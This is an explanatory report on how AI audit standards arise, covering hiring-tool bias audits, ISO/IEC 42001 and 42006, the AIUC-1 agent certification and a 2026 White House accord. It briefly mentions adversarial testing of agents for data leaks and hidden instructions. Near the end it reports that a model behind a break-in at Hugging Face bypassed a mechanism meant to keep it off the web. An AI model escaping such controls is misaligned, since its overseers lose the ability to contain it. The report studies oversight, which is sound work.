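# How audit standards for AI systems come about: industry agreement, legislation and litigation

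## What is an AI audit standard, and what must it settle?

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. An audit standard is a document or legal text that sets some or all of the terms of the audit: the criteria, the methods, the auditor's access and qualifications, and the form of the report. Standards bodies, groups of companies, legislatures and agencies all write standards, and occasionally the terms result from a lawsuit.

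The field is young, and most of the written work on it gets by without a standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the documents cite an established standard or certification and that over half name no auditor role. About two thirds of those audits were proposals or concepts, so the figures describe research better than they describe commerce. Legislators have gone ahead regardless. New York City, for one, passed a law in 2021 that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, observe that lawmakers who address audit quality at all have mostly dealt with the auditor's independence, and have left the procedure to the auditor. (The authors work for BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, which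 gives them experience of the problem and also a stake in it.)

Suppose an employer uses a tool that reads CVs and recommends each applicant for interview or rejection, and hires an auditor to check it for discrimination. Without a standard to follow, two competent and honest auditors can examine the same tool and reach opposite conclusions.

### Audits, evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

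The international standards organisations ISO and IEC use the term "conformity assessment" for showing that something meets specified requirements. Their shared vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines an audit as obtaining information about an object and judging how far it meets requirements set beforehand. An auditor who studies the CV tool and only afterwards decides what counts as unfair has not carried out an audit by this definition.

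A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, for instance how many programming tasks a model completes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or its developer, and reserves "audit" for a systematic process in which a qualified party gives assurance that claims are accurate or that a company meets a standard. Auditors often run evaluations as part of an audit, and *Audit Cards* (2025) describes the evaluation as the test inside the audit. If the CV tool recommends 58% of White applicants and 52% of Black applicants, those rates are an evaluation result, which becomes an audit finding once somebody compares it with a criterion.

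Lam and colleagues distinguish audits from impact assessments by what they produce. An audit reaches a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. An impact assessment produces an open-ended list of possible harms, often ranked, and companies usually do it themselves.

Gaia-X's *Certification* reproduces the ISO/IEC definition of certification as a third party's statement that something has met the requirements. An audit often supplies the evidence, but many audits end in a report without a certificate. A certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee, according to a note in Gaia-X's *Attestation*. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial.

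### Seven choices

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) include the aim that auditors working separately should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Any audit standard can fairly be judged by that aim. Whether auditors achieve it depends on seven choices: the object of the audit, the criteria, the test method, the auditor's qualifications and independence, access to information, the form of the report, and the consequence of failure. A standard can make each choice or leave it to the auditor and the client.

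The employer's auditor must first decide what "the tool" is. It could be the underlying language model, the vendor's product, the product as this employer has configured it, or the vendor's whole process for building and checking models. The version also matters. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran 24,024 paired job postings through each of 14 language models and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. Where models favoured Black-coded names, the gap ranged from 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. If a vendor switches to a newer model, its existing audit report may therefore no longer describe the product's bias.

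Next come the criteria. US employment practice supplies a well-known one, the four-fifths rule. Write $s_g$ for the share of group $g$ that the tool recommends, and $s_h$ for the share in the most-selected group. The impact ratio is

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_h}$$

A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the gap is also statistically significant. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, test for that with

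$$z = \frac{|s_g - s_h|}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_g}+\frac{1}{n_h}\right)}}$$

where $n_g$ and $n_h$ are the numbers of applicants and $\hat{p}$ is the share recommended across both groups together. The gap is significant if $z$ reaches 1.96.

Two auditors could apply this seemingly precise rule without any arithmetic errors and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose the CV tool screens applicants for two jobs. For warehouse work, 500 White and 500 Black applicants apply, and the tool recommends 300 of each. For analyst posts, 100 of each apply, and it recommends 50 White and 30 Black applicants. An auditor who pools the jobs gets rates of 58.3% and 55%, a ratio of 0.94 and a $z$ of about 1.2, so the tool passes. An auditor who tests each job separately gets a ratio of 0.6 and a $z$ of about 2.9 for the analyst posts, so the tool fails.

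Something close to this happened with pymetrics, a vendor whose tool scores applicants on online games rather than CVs. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. Across all positions, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applications, a ratio of 0.90. But when they analysed positions separately, 10.62% of those they could test showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Without a correction for running hundreds of tests at once, the share of positions rises to 17.6%, so the result also depends on a statistical convention. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, which makes all these numbers less certain than they look. Still, the argument for separate analysis seems right, because the US guidelines apply job by job and people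 apply for particular positions.

Six years earlier, in the summer of 2020, a Northeastern University team had audited the same vendor and found that its safeguards reasonably ensured compliance with the four-fifths rule. The two results are compatible. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, examined the code that tests each model before release, using a database with equal numbers from each protected group. They did not examine the vendor's checks on deployed models. They had also agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black men or Asian women. They did not ask whether the games predict job performance, either. This omission is common, and it matters because a CV tool that chose applicants by tossing a fair coin would tend to satisfy the four-fifths rule. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) relays a warning that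 audits confined to parity between groups can approve flawed tools.

Even when the object and criteria are settled, the test method can reverse an audit's result. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) built 620 CVs that differed only in a closing section carrying ethnic or cultural cues, and had nine language models compare them in pairs. When the researchers forbade ties, they got an apparent selection-rate ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator, less than half the four-fifths threshold. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie, and the disparity disappeared. Under forced choice, the models had strongly favoured whichever CV came first. Chen and Xiao conclude that the 0.39 is an artefact, and their scoring test supports this, since minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. But some employers need a strict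 ranking and never let the tool declare a tie, so an auditor working for one of them could reasonably reply that forced choice is closer to real use.

Researchers also disagree about who should run the tests. In Lam and colleagues' procedure, the vendor tests its own system and the auditor checks the quality of the evidence, partly because people who did the testing are badly placed to judge it impartially. Brookings' 2021 *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* instead recommends that auditors have direct access to the data, code or models and not assume good faith.

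The answer depends a good deal on what the auditor can access. Brookings compares the pymetrics audit with one that the consultancy ORCAA carried out for HireVue, another hiring vendor. ORCAA read the documentation for a single assessment and talked to staff and outsiders. The Northeastern team that audited pymetrics got source code, internal manuals and one complete set of client data, and kept its test plans secret from the company. Both audits found that the vendor met a legal bar for non-discrimination, but they relied on very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show such differences. At the lowest level, the auditor relies on what the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception, which Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet do. The pymetrics audit falls well short of the highest level, since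 its auditors assumed that the company had shown them representative code.

Few laws require auditors to have any particular qualification. Lam and colleagues want standardised training and accreditation. They consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the audited company, or if it works under strict safeguards when that company pays. The Northeastern team took its fee as a grant to the university and received all of it before delivering any findings. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the employer's auditor would be "second-party", because the auditor acts for a user of the tool. Writers on AI policy usually use "third-party auditor" more loosely to mean anyone outside the audited company, including an auditor whom that company pays.

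A standard must also settle what the audit report contains and who can see it. HireVue put its audit behind a non-disclosure agreement and, according to Brookings, misrepresented it in a press release. The pymetrics contract let the auditors publish unfavourable results after the company had 30 days to fix the problems. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its scope, its assurance level, its reasoning and the conditions under which its conclusion no longer holds. A reader of the two imaginary CV reports would then at least learn that one auditor pooled the jobs and the other did not.

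A failed audit may have no consequences. Amazon discovered that its own CV-analysis tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but the public found out only years later, from a Reuters reporter. Under a standard, a failed audit can lead to a repair deadline, the loss of a certificate, a fine, or a ban on using the tool. The choice of consequence affects all the other choices. For example, a vendor that faces a ban has far more reason to look for an auditor who pools.

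### How US financial auditing got its standards

Financial auditors once had a similar freedom. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson and Robbins, an American drug company, had reported roughly $19 million of stock and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had followed the custom of the time and had neither counted the stock nor written to the supposed customers. In 1939 the accountants' professional body made both steps normal procedure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, held hearings and chose to leave the detailed rules to the profession. But from 1941 it required auditors to state that they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase the profession took several more years to define.

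That arrangement lasted until the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then moved the auditing standards for public companies to a new non-profit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. *Financial Assurance* (2024), by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, explains that the board registers, inspects and can discipline audit firms, while the SEC approves its rules, standards and budget. Accounting standards, which govern how a company presents its figures rather than how an auditor checks them, stayed with the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose work the SEC recognises as authoritative. The same division exists for AI, where the four-fifths rule is a test for the tool and an audit standard has to specify how an auditor applies that test.

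### Routes, and reasons to accept the result

Two of the three routes to a standard appear in this history. The 1939 procedures came from industry agreement, though with a regulator watching, and the 2002 board came from legislation. The third route is litigation. Brookings notes that a financial auditor who departs from the accepted standards has a harder time defending the work when investors sue, so standards that accountants wrote for themselves are used to judge their work in court. The parties to a lawsuit can also write audit terms directly into a settlement.

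A voluntary standard is one that no law obliges a company to follow. A company must meet an imposed standard because a statute, regulator, court order or binding settlement requires it. These are the ends of a scale, and much of financial reporting lies in between, with private experts writing the text and a public agency giving it force. The CV tool could sit at several points on the scale without a word of the standard changing. The vendor might adopt a test on its own initiative, a large customer might insist on it by contract, or a city might make it a condition of use. (Courts, insurers and procurement offices can all push a voluntary text towards the imposed end.)

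Political scientists distinguish three grounds for accepting a standard. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which rests on who takes part, from output legitimacy, which rests on how well the result works. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which rests on how fair and open the procedure is. A standard can have one kind of legitimacy and lack another. Accountants wrote the post-1939 standards with little input from investors, and people largely accepted them while they seemed to work, until the Enron scandal damaged their output legitimacy. Assessments of the system that replaced them are mixed. NTIA called its public-private structure relatively effective, but three years earlier Brookings found the oversight board's effect on the market uncertain. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) nonetheless proposes a standing body of this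 general kind for AI.

Whether the CV tool's audit pools jobs or separates them is a technical detail to a vendor, but for the 70 Black analyst applicants the tool rejected, it determines whether the audit records any problem. Input legitimacy depends on whether anyone in their position had a say in that choice, and throughput legitimacy depends on whether they could have found out who made it and why.

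## How do companies and standards bodies write audit standards themselves?

The rejected analyst applicants would have only an indirect say in an ISO/IEC standard. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, one for each country, and only those bodies vote. An applicant in Britain who disliked a draft would have to persuade BSI, the British body, to oppose it, and one in the United States would have to persuade ANSI.

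### The ISO/IEC procedure

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42, for which ANSI runs the secretariat. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook of the two organisations, a text goes through six stages:

1. Proposal. Some countries are "participating members" of the subcommittee, which means that they have undertaken to vote and to do the work. Two thirds of those that vote must approve the idea, and at least five (four in a small committee) must promise experts.
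2. Working draft. The experts write a text together in a working group. Countries nominate them, but they do not vote as delegations.
3. Committee draft. The participating members comment and the experts revise, until the subcommittee's leaders judge that there is consensus. The Directives define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues, so one unhappy country need not stop a draft.
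4. Enquiry draft. Every member country may vote, including those outside the subcommittee. Voting lasts twelve weeks.
5. Final draft. Countries vote yes or no over eight weeks. A committee can skip this stage if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes.
6. Publication, followed at least every five years by a review in which countries confirm, revise or withdraw the standard.

The enquiry draft and the final draft each need at least two thirds of the participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

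If 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against, the draft passes the first test with 70% in favour. It fails the second if no other country votes, because 30% of the votes are against and the limit is 25%. If six more countries vote in favour, the share against falls to exactly 25% and the draft passes. Slightly more than a quarter of the voting countries can therefore block a standard. A company of any size can block one only by persuading national bodies to vote against it.

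ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, went through this procedure between about 2020 and 2023. Working group 1 of SC 42 produced the final draft, dated 22 September 2023, and the ballot on it ran from 6 October to 1 December (ISO, 2023). The standard was published on 18 December, though ISO's catalogue had listed it as due on 26 August (ISO, 2023). ISO normally allows a project at most 36 months, so counting back from the due date, work probably began around August 2020. That means it took about 40 months, with ChatGPT released about two thirds of the way through.

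The subcommittee may have been able to finish partly because requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibility and reviews risk go out of date slowly. A text about models would have become badly outdated over those months.

The companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the rules for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) released the final draft in February 2025 and moved it to the publication stage in April. The standard appeared in July, more than four months after its due date.

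Most of the money comes from the experts' employers, who pay for their time, and from readers, who buy the text. The employers include AI companies, consultancies, universities and governments. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31 pages of 42006, which is trivial for a vendor but less so for a job applicant who wants to know how auditors are supposed to work.

### What a 42001 certificate means

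ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them (ISO 2023, scope statement). Each organisation must run an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which it governs its AI. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It then decides which of the 38 controls in an annex it needs, and records its choices and reasons in a "statement of applicability".

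An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors check whether its management system exists, operates in practice and meets the standard. The certificate attests to this for the part of the organisation within the audit's scope, but not that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe. Under 42006, every certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services.

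So the vendor of the CV tool could not put a 42001 mark on the tool, but it could hold a certificate while the tool recommended 50% of White and 30% of Black analyst applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no impact ratio or maximum error rate. An auditor could find that the vendor conformed if it had assessed the risk of discrimination and dealt with it by its own documented process. The auditor would object if the vendor's policy required a yearly check of selection rates and nobody had run one. The certificate has some value to an employer, since a vendor with no process is unlikely to notice a problem, but it is no substitute for an audit of the tool.

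The text of 42006 that ISO (2025) published is much more specific about auditors than about AI systems. It requires each auditor to have:

- professional education or training equivalent to university level;
- four years in a full-time IT or data-protection job, plus a year or more of work connected with AI;
- 24 hours of relevant training;
- recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits, under supervision.

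One year of AI-related work seems like little experience for judging how a company trains a language model. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring the team as a whole to understand the client's technology. A team leader must normally have learned under someone who has conducted three 42001 audits. Few such people existed in 2025, so for up to two years after the year of publication, leaders may substitute information security audits.

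ISO/IEC 42006 sets strict rules on certifiers' independence. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It must hold liability insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

The rule on access leaves more to the certifier's judgment. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data, and decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it cannot, the audit may not go ahead until the client grants access. Two certifiers could reasonably disagree about this, and the client, which pays for the audit, can choose between them.

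Certifiers had been working for some time before these rules existed. BSI had already certified businesses to 42001, including KPMG Australia, when it presented 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) notes that BSI also represents the UK in international standards work. BSI therefore casts the British vote on the rules for certifiers while selling certificates itself. It has relevant experience, but it also gains if the rules shut out cheaper competitors.

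### AIUC-1 and the agents that 42001 does not test

Companies that buy AI agents, which use tools and take actions for a user, often want to know how the agents themselves behave. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), wrote a standard for these buyers, AIUC-1, and launched publicly with it in July 2025. Fifteen months later, AIUC had a partnership with the main US accountants' body. By comparison, ISO and IEC took nearly nineteen months just to add rules for certifiers to 42001.

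AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. A vendor hires an auditor whom AIUC has accredited. According to Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, certification requires the auditor to review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent to face thousands of adversarial prompts, such as attempts to make it leak data or follow hidden instructions. AIUC runs the technical tests and repeats them every quarter between annual audits. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that an organisation that already governs its AI may get through certification in five to ten weeks.

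Quarterly retests address a weakness of annual certificates, since a vendor may change its model several times a year. AIUC also updates the standard itself every quarter. This keeps it current, but certificates from January and October may then be based on different criteria, so a buyer comparing two vendors has to check the dates.

The controls also vary in how much testing they require. In the society domain, which covers catastrophic harm, vendors must "implement or document" guardrails against misuse for cyber-attacks, according to CompliancePoint's summary. Security executive Lenny Zeltser warns buyers in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that paperwork alone can satisfy some requirements in this domain and the safety domain. Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data, and has the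 most to gain from a narrow choice.

Investors funded AIUC's work on its standard, AIUC-1. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* lists a $15 million first round led by Nat Friedman's fund, whose participants included Ben Mann, a founder of the AI developer Anthropic. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports a further $40 million in September 2026. AIUC drafted the standard with input from the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. It also consults a consortium of corporate security chiefs. Schellman, AIUC's first accredited auditor, put the consortium at 60 or more members, and it has since grown to over 250.

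These people mostly work for companies that buy agents, and buyers have good reason to want a demanding test. But some companies involved in the standard have also adopted it. Mindgard names UiPath and ElevenLabs among the companies that gave technical advice on the standard, and LRQA, another assurance firm, names both among the standard's early adopters. KPMG announced in a single statement that it had obtained a certificate and would join the consortium. Members only advise AIUC, which makes the decisions, so an objector has no vote and no equivalent of BSI to lobby.

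### How insurance is supposed to keep AIUC-1 honest

AIUC certifies AI agents and also sells insurance for them. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the audit result determines whether a vendor can get cover and at what price. In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compares this to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, received what TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) calls the first policy for an AI agent. It covers leaked data and financial losses from hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make up.

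AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and profits from the insurance policies that the certificates make possible. Zeltser cites the security writer Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the scheme to credit ratings before 2008, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that ratings agencies lost no money when a rating was wrong, whereas an insurer that certifies a bad agent has to pay the claims.

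A small calculation shows what this reply depends on. Let $g$ be what AIUC earns by passing an agent that should have failed, $\Delta L$ the extra claims it should expect as a result, and $k$ the share of claims that AIUC itself bears. Leniency is profitable if

$$g > k\,\Delta L$$

Suppose that $g$ is $100,000 and $\Delta L$ is $500,000. If AIUC bears every claim, it loses $400,000 by passing the agent. If other insurers bear 90% of the claims, AIUC pays $50,000 and makes a net gain of $50,000. AIUC breaks even when it bears 20% of the claims.

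These numbers are invented, but the share matters because traditional insurers back AIUC's policies, according to TBPN Digest. Those insurers therefore have their own reason to insist on strict audits. It is less clear whether they can tell a strict audit of an AI agent from a lax one, since they have little claims history to go on.

Even an insurer that bears the whole risk has a financial stake only in losses that somebody can claim for, such as those from a leak of customer data. An applicant whom a biased tool rejects usually never learns why, and so never sues. A catastrophe could exceed the limit of any policy, and the insurer pays nothing beyond that limit. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a decent reason to be careful about ordinary commercial failures, but a much weaker one in the society domain, where the controls require the least testing.

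### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which has far more standing and sets professional rules for US accountants. The AICPA owns SOC 2, an examination in which an accounting firm reports on how a service company protects its customers' data. Large customers commonly ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report, but SOC 2 does not cover dangers particular to agents, such as hidden instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

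The AICPA and AIUC's new assurance offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It is still a pilot, and the full launch is planned for early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy.

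The AICPA and AIUC revise their halves of the offering in quite different ways. Ten days after news of the partnership, the AICPA published a draft update of the SOC 2 criteria, which anyone can comment on until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). The AICPA is free to ignore the comments, but critics can at least read the draft and know where and by when to respond. AIUC revises its half each quarter with advice from its consortium.

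The accountants' involvement may ease some of the worry about auditors, since their profession has independence rules and can discipline members. But Zeltser observes that SOC 2 also has credibility problems, because vendors choose their auditor and some firms compete by promising a fast and easy report.

### AVERI's four levels

AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded after leading policy research at OpenAI, works on standards for auditing frontier developers but performs no audits. It therefore has no audit clients to lose. In January 2026 it led the paper by Brundage and colleagues that proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They differ as follows:

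| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public material, depends less on the company's word and examines risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
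| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted, and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A high assurance level does not mean that a company is safe, since an AAL-2 audit could conclude, with more confidence than an AAL-1 audit, that the company's safeguards are poor. The levels also don't define what counts as passing, so an auditor still needs criteria, which under this proposal would come from the company's own policies, regulations and good industry practice.

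Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models used only internally, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. They also propose that an audit finding lapse automatically once its assumptions stop holding. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get a periodic deep review, with an extra one after a new release or a serious incident, and software would monitor the things that change daily. This scope is much wider than that of 42001, which covers a management system, or AIUC-1, which covers a single agent.

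No country or company voted on the levels. The paper lists 48 authors from universities, policy institutes, evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few businesses. None gives a frontier developer as an affiliation, though several used to work for one. Authors do not necessarily agree with everything in the paper, so their number is weaker evidence of consensus than a vote would be.

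AVERI's early funders included AIUC and the philanthropic organisations Halcyon Futures and Coefficient Giving. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, and the paper recommends that governments buying AI require frontier companies to have explicit insurance for AI risks, which would enlarge AIUC's market. There are good independent arguments for that recommendation, and the paper hardly reads like marketing for AIUC, since it also proposes a public-interest body to oversee auditors, which would presumably constrain the company. Still, the overlap matters to anyone who sees AVERI as the disinterested alternative to commercial standards.

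### Material from the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, publishes technical reports that auditors can use. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and its member companies fund it. The reports describe how developers assess dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds and work with outside assessors. An auditor can learn from them what the leading companies regard as good practice, and can ask a company that does less to explain why. The reports are not binding and include no criteria for passing an audit, and outsiders have no formal role in approving them.

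MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades it from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them. Most of the grades depend on how the chatbot compares with reference models, so results are easy to compare across vendors but give little indication of whether the reference models are safe enough. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, AILuminate provides a test method and a scale, and an auditor still has to decide what grade a given use requires.

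### Why companies take part

Zeltser thinks buyer demand is the clearest reason for a vendor to get an AIUC-1 certificate, and a vendor that gets one early can also shape the discussion about security. Since June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) has listed AIUC-1 certification in its public registry, which saves buyers work because they can look up several vendors at once instead of sending each a questionnaire. Certification can also lower the price of insurance, or make cover available at all.

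Auditors and consultants are an important force behind new standards, since each standard gives them another service to sell. Schellman certifies companies to 42001 and audits them against AIUC-1. When KPMG announced its own certificate, it mentioned a "broader assurance relationship" with AIUC.

Then there is regulation. Kvist told Fortune that top-down rules are hard to get right and that the companies' voluntary safety commitments were already eroding, so insurance offers a third way. A company that expects a law anyway has a different reason to join: it may be able to write the text that the law later uses. ISO prints a notice on its final drafts, including that of 42001, asking reviewers to consider that national regulations may one day refer to them. (In the European Union, 42001 creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, for which European bodies write separate harmonised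 standards.)

### Do only developers know enough?

Critics say that standards written by industry lack credibility because the audited companies, or firms that depend on them for income, choose the tests. The usual reply is that nobody else could choose the tests well, because developers know how they train their models and where the safeguards fail, and much of this is confidential.

This reply has some merit. Brundage and colleagues, who object to companies "checking their own homework", accept that many details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They also admit that nobody yet has the methods for AAL-3 or AAL-4, and outsiders are unlikely to develop them without access to a developer's systems. A standard written without knowledge of how models work could easily require the wrong test, such as the forced-choice comparison of CVs, whose results mostly reflected which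 CV came first.

A developer knows facts about its own system that an auditor can get through access, but this knowledge gives the developer no special authority to decide what counts as good enough. McKesson and Robbins knew its own warehouses better than any accountant did, and that was a reason to make auditors count the stock. The standards themselves suggest that knowledge of a system can be separated from the authority to judge it. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the client to disclose what it intends to withhold and lets the certifier judge whether an audit is still possible. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria, rather than only checking the ones a company picked.

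Former staff of AI companies also have this expertise, and they helped write both the AALs and AIUC-1. The need for expertise is therefore a good reason to consult developers at length and to give auditors much deeper access, but not to let developers make the final decisions about the standards.

It is harder to say whether any of these standards makes AI systems safer. The public case for AIUC-1 rests on how many prompts the testers send and how many security chiefs belong to the consortium. Comparing how often certified and uncertified agents fail would be more convincing, and AIUC's claims records may eventually allow that if AIUC publishes them. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating an "auditor of auditors" rather than waiting for the market to sort good auditors from bad. It would be a non-profit modelled on the US accounting oversight board, with the power to revoke an auditor's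 accreditation, and a government would have to give its standards final approval.

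## What happens when governments and companies agree on audits without a statute that spells them out?

A government can get companies to accept audits without passing a law that sets out the terms. In September 2026 the White House and six companies signed a one-page accord under which outsiders are to check the safety controls on frontier AI. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act already obliged developers to evaluate their riskiest models, and a group of independent experts worked out the details in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

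### The White House accord

In late September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the accord to their conversation. Zuckerberg discussed some principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September, where the company leaders agreed to it. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Zuckerberg was still its main author, and he runs one of the companies that the auditors are supposed to examine.

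President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out in some detail:

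1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
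4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees to it that problems get fixed.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. But financial auditors work from accounting and auditing standards that have no equivalent under the accord. Of the seven choices an audit standard must settle, the accord clearly settles one, that the audit covers the company's controls. It partly settles two more, since the auditor must be independent in some sense and the report must at least reach the board committee. It doesn't specify the criteria, the test method, the auditor's access or any consequence of failure beyond the company's duty to fix what the auditor finds.

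The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may fill in the missing parts later. They also agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Until that happens, there is no penalty for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". US consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a signatory that advertised an audit it never had could face legal action, but one that hired a lenient auditor would have kept its promise.

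Signing also required fairly little change from the six companies. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that they had already adopted several of the practices. The leading developers already had the controls in the first layer, but these sometimes failed. For example, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. An outside check on such mechanisms would be useful, which makes the choice of auditor more important.

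### Who counts as independent?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then each use an external auditor and meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. At one, the consultancy that helped design the developer's controls might read some documents for two weeks and report no problems. At the other, a research group with no other ties to the company might spend three months with a model whose safeguards are off.

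Desai runs Schellman, the AIUC-1 auditor, and so sells assessments of this kind. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN made a similar plea in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing in part that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful ones. Both firms would probably gain from a rule that only accredited auditors may do the work. That commercial interest is a reason to be careful about the remedy, since such a rule could exclude research groups that know far more about testing frontier models than most audit firms do. Desai does allow that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary. Anyone can still confirm the objection itself by reading the accord's single page.

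The administration had defended self-regulation in general earlier, on the day of the signing. Trump argued that the companies have every reason to behave because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, and that they would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Johnson described the accord as a set of voluntary commitments that creates expectations. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, was more emphatic, crediting the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

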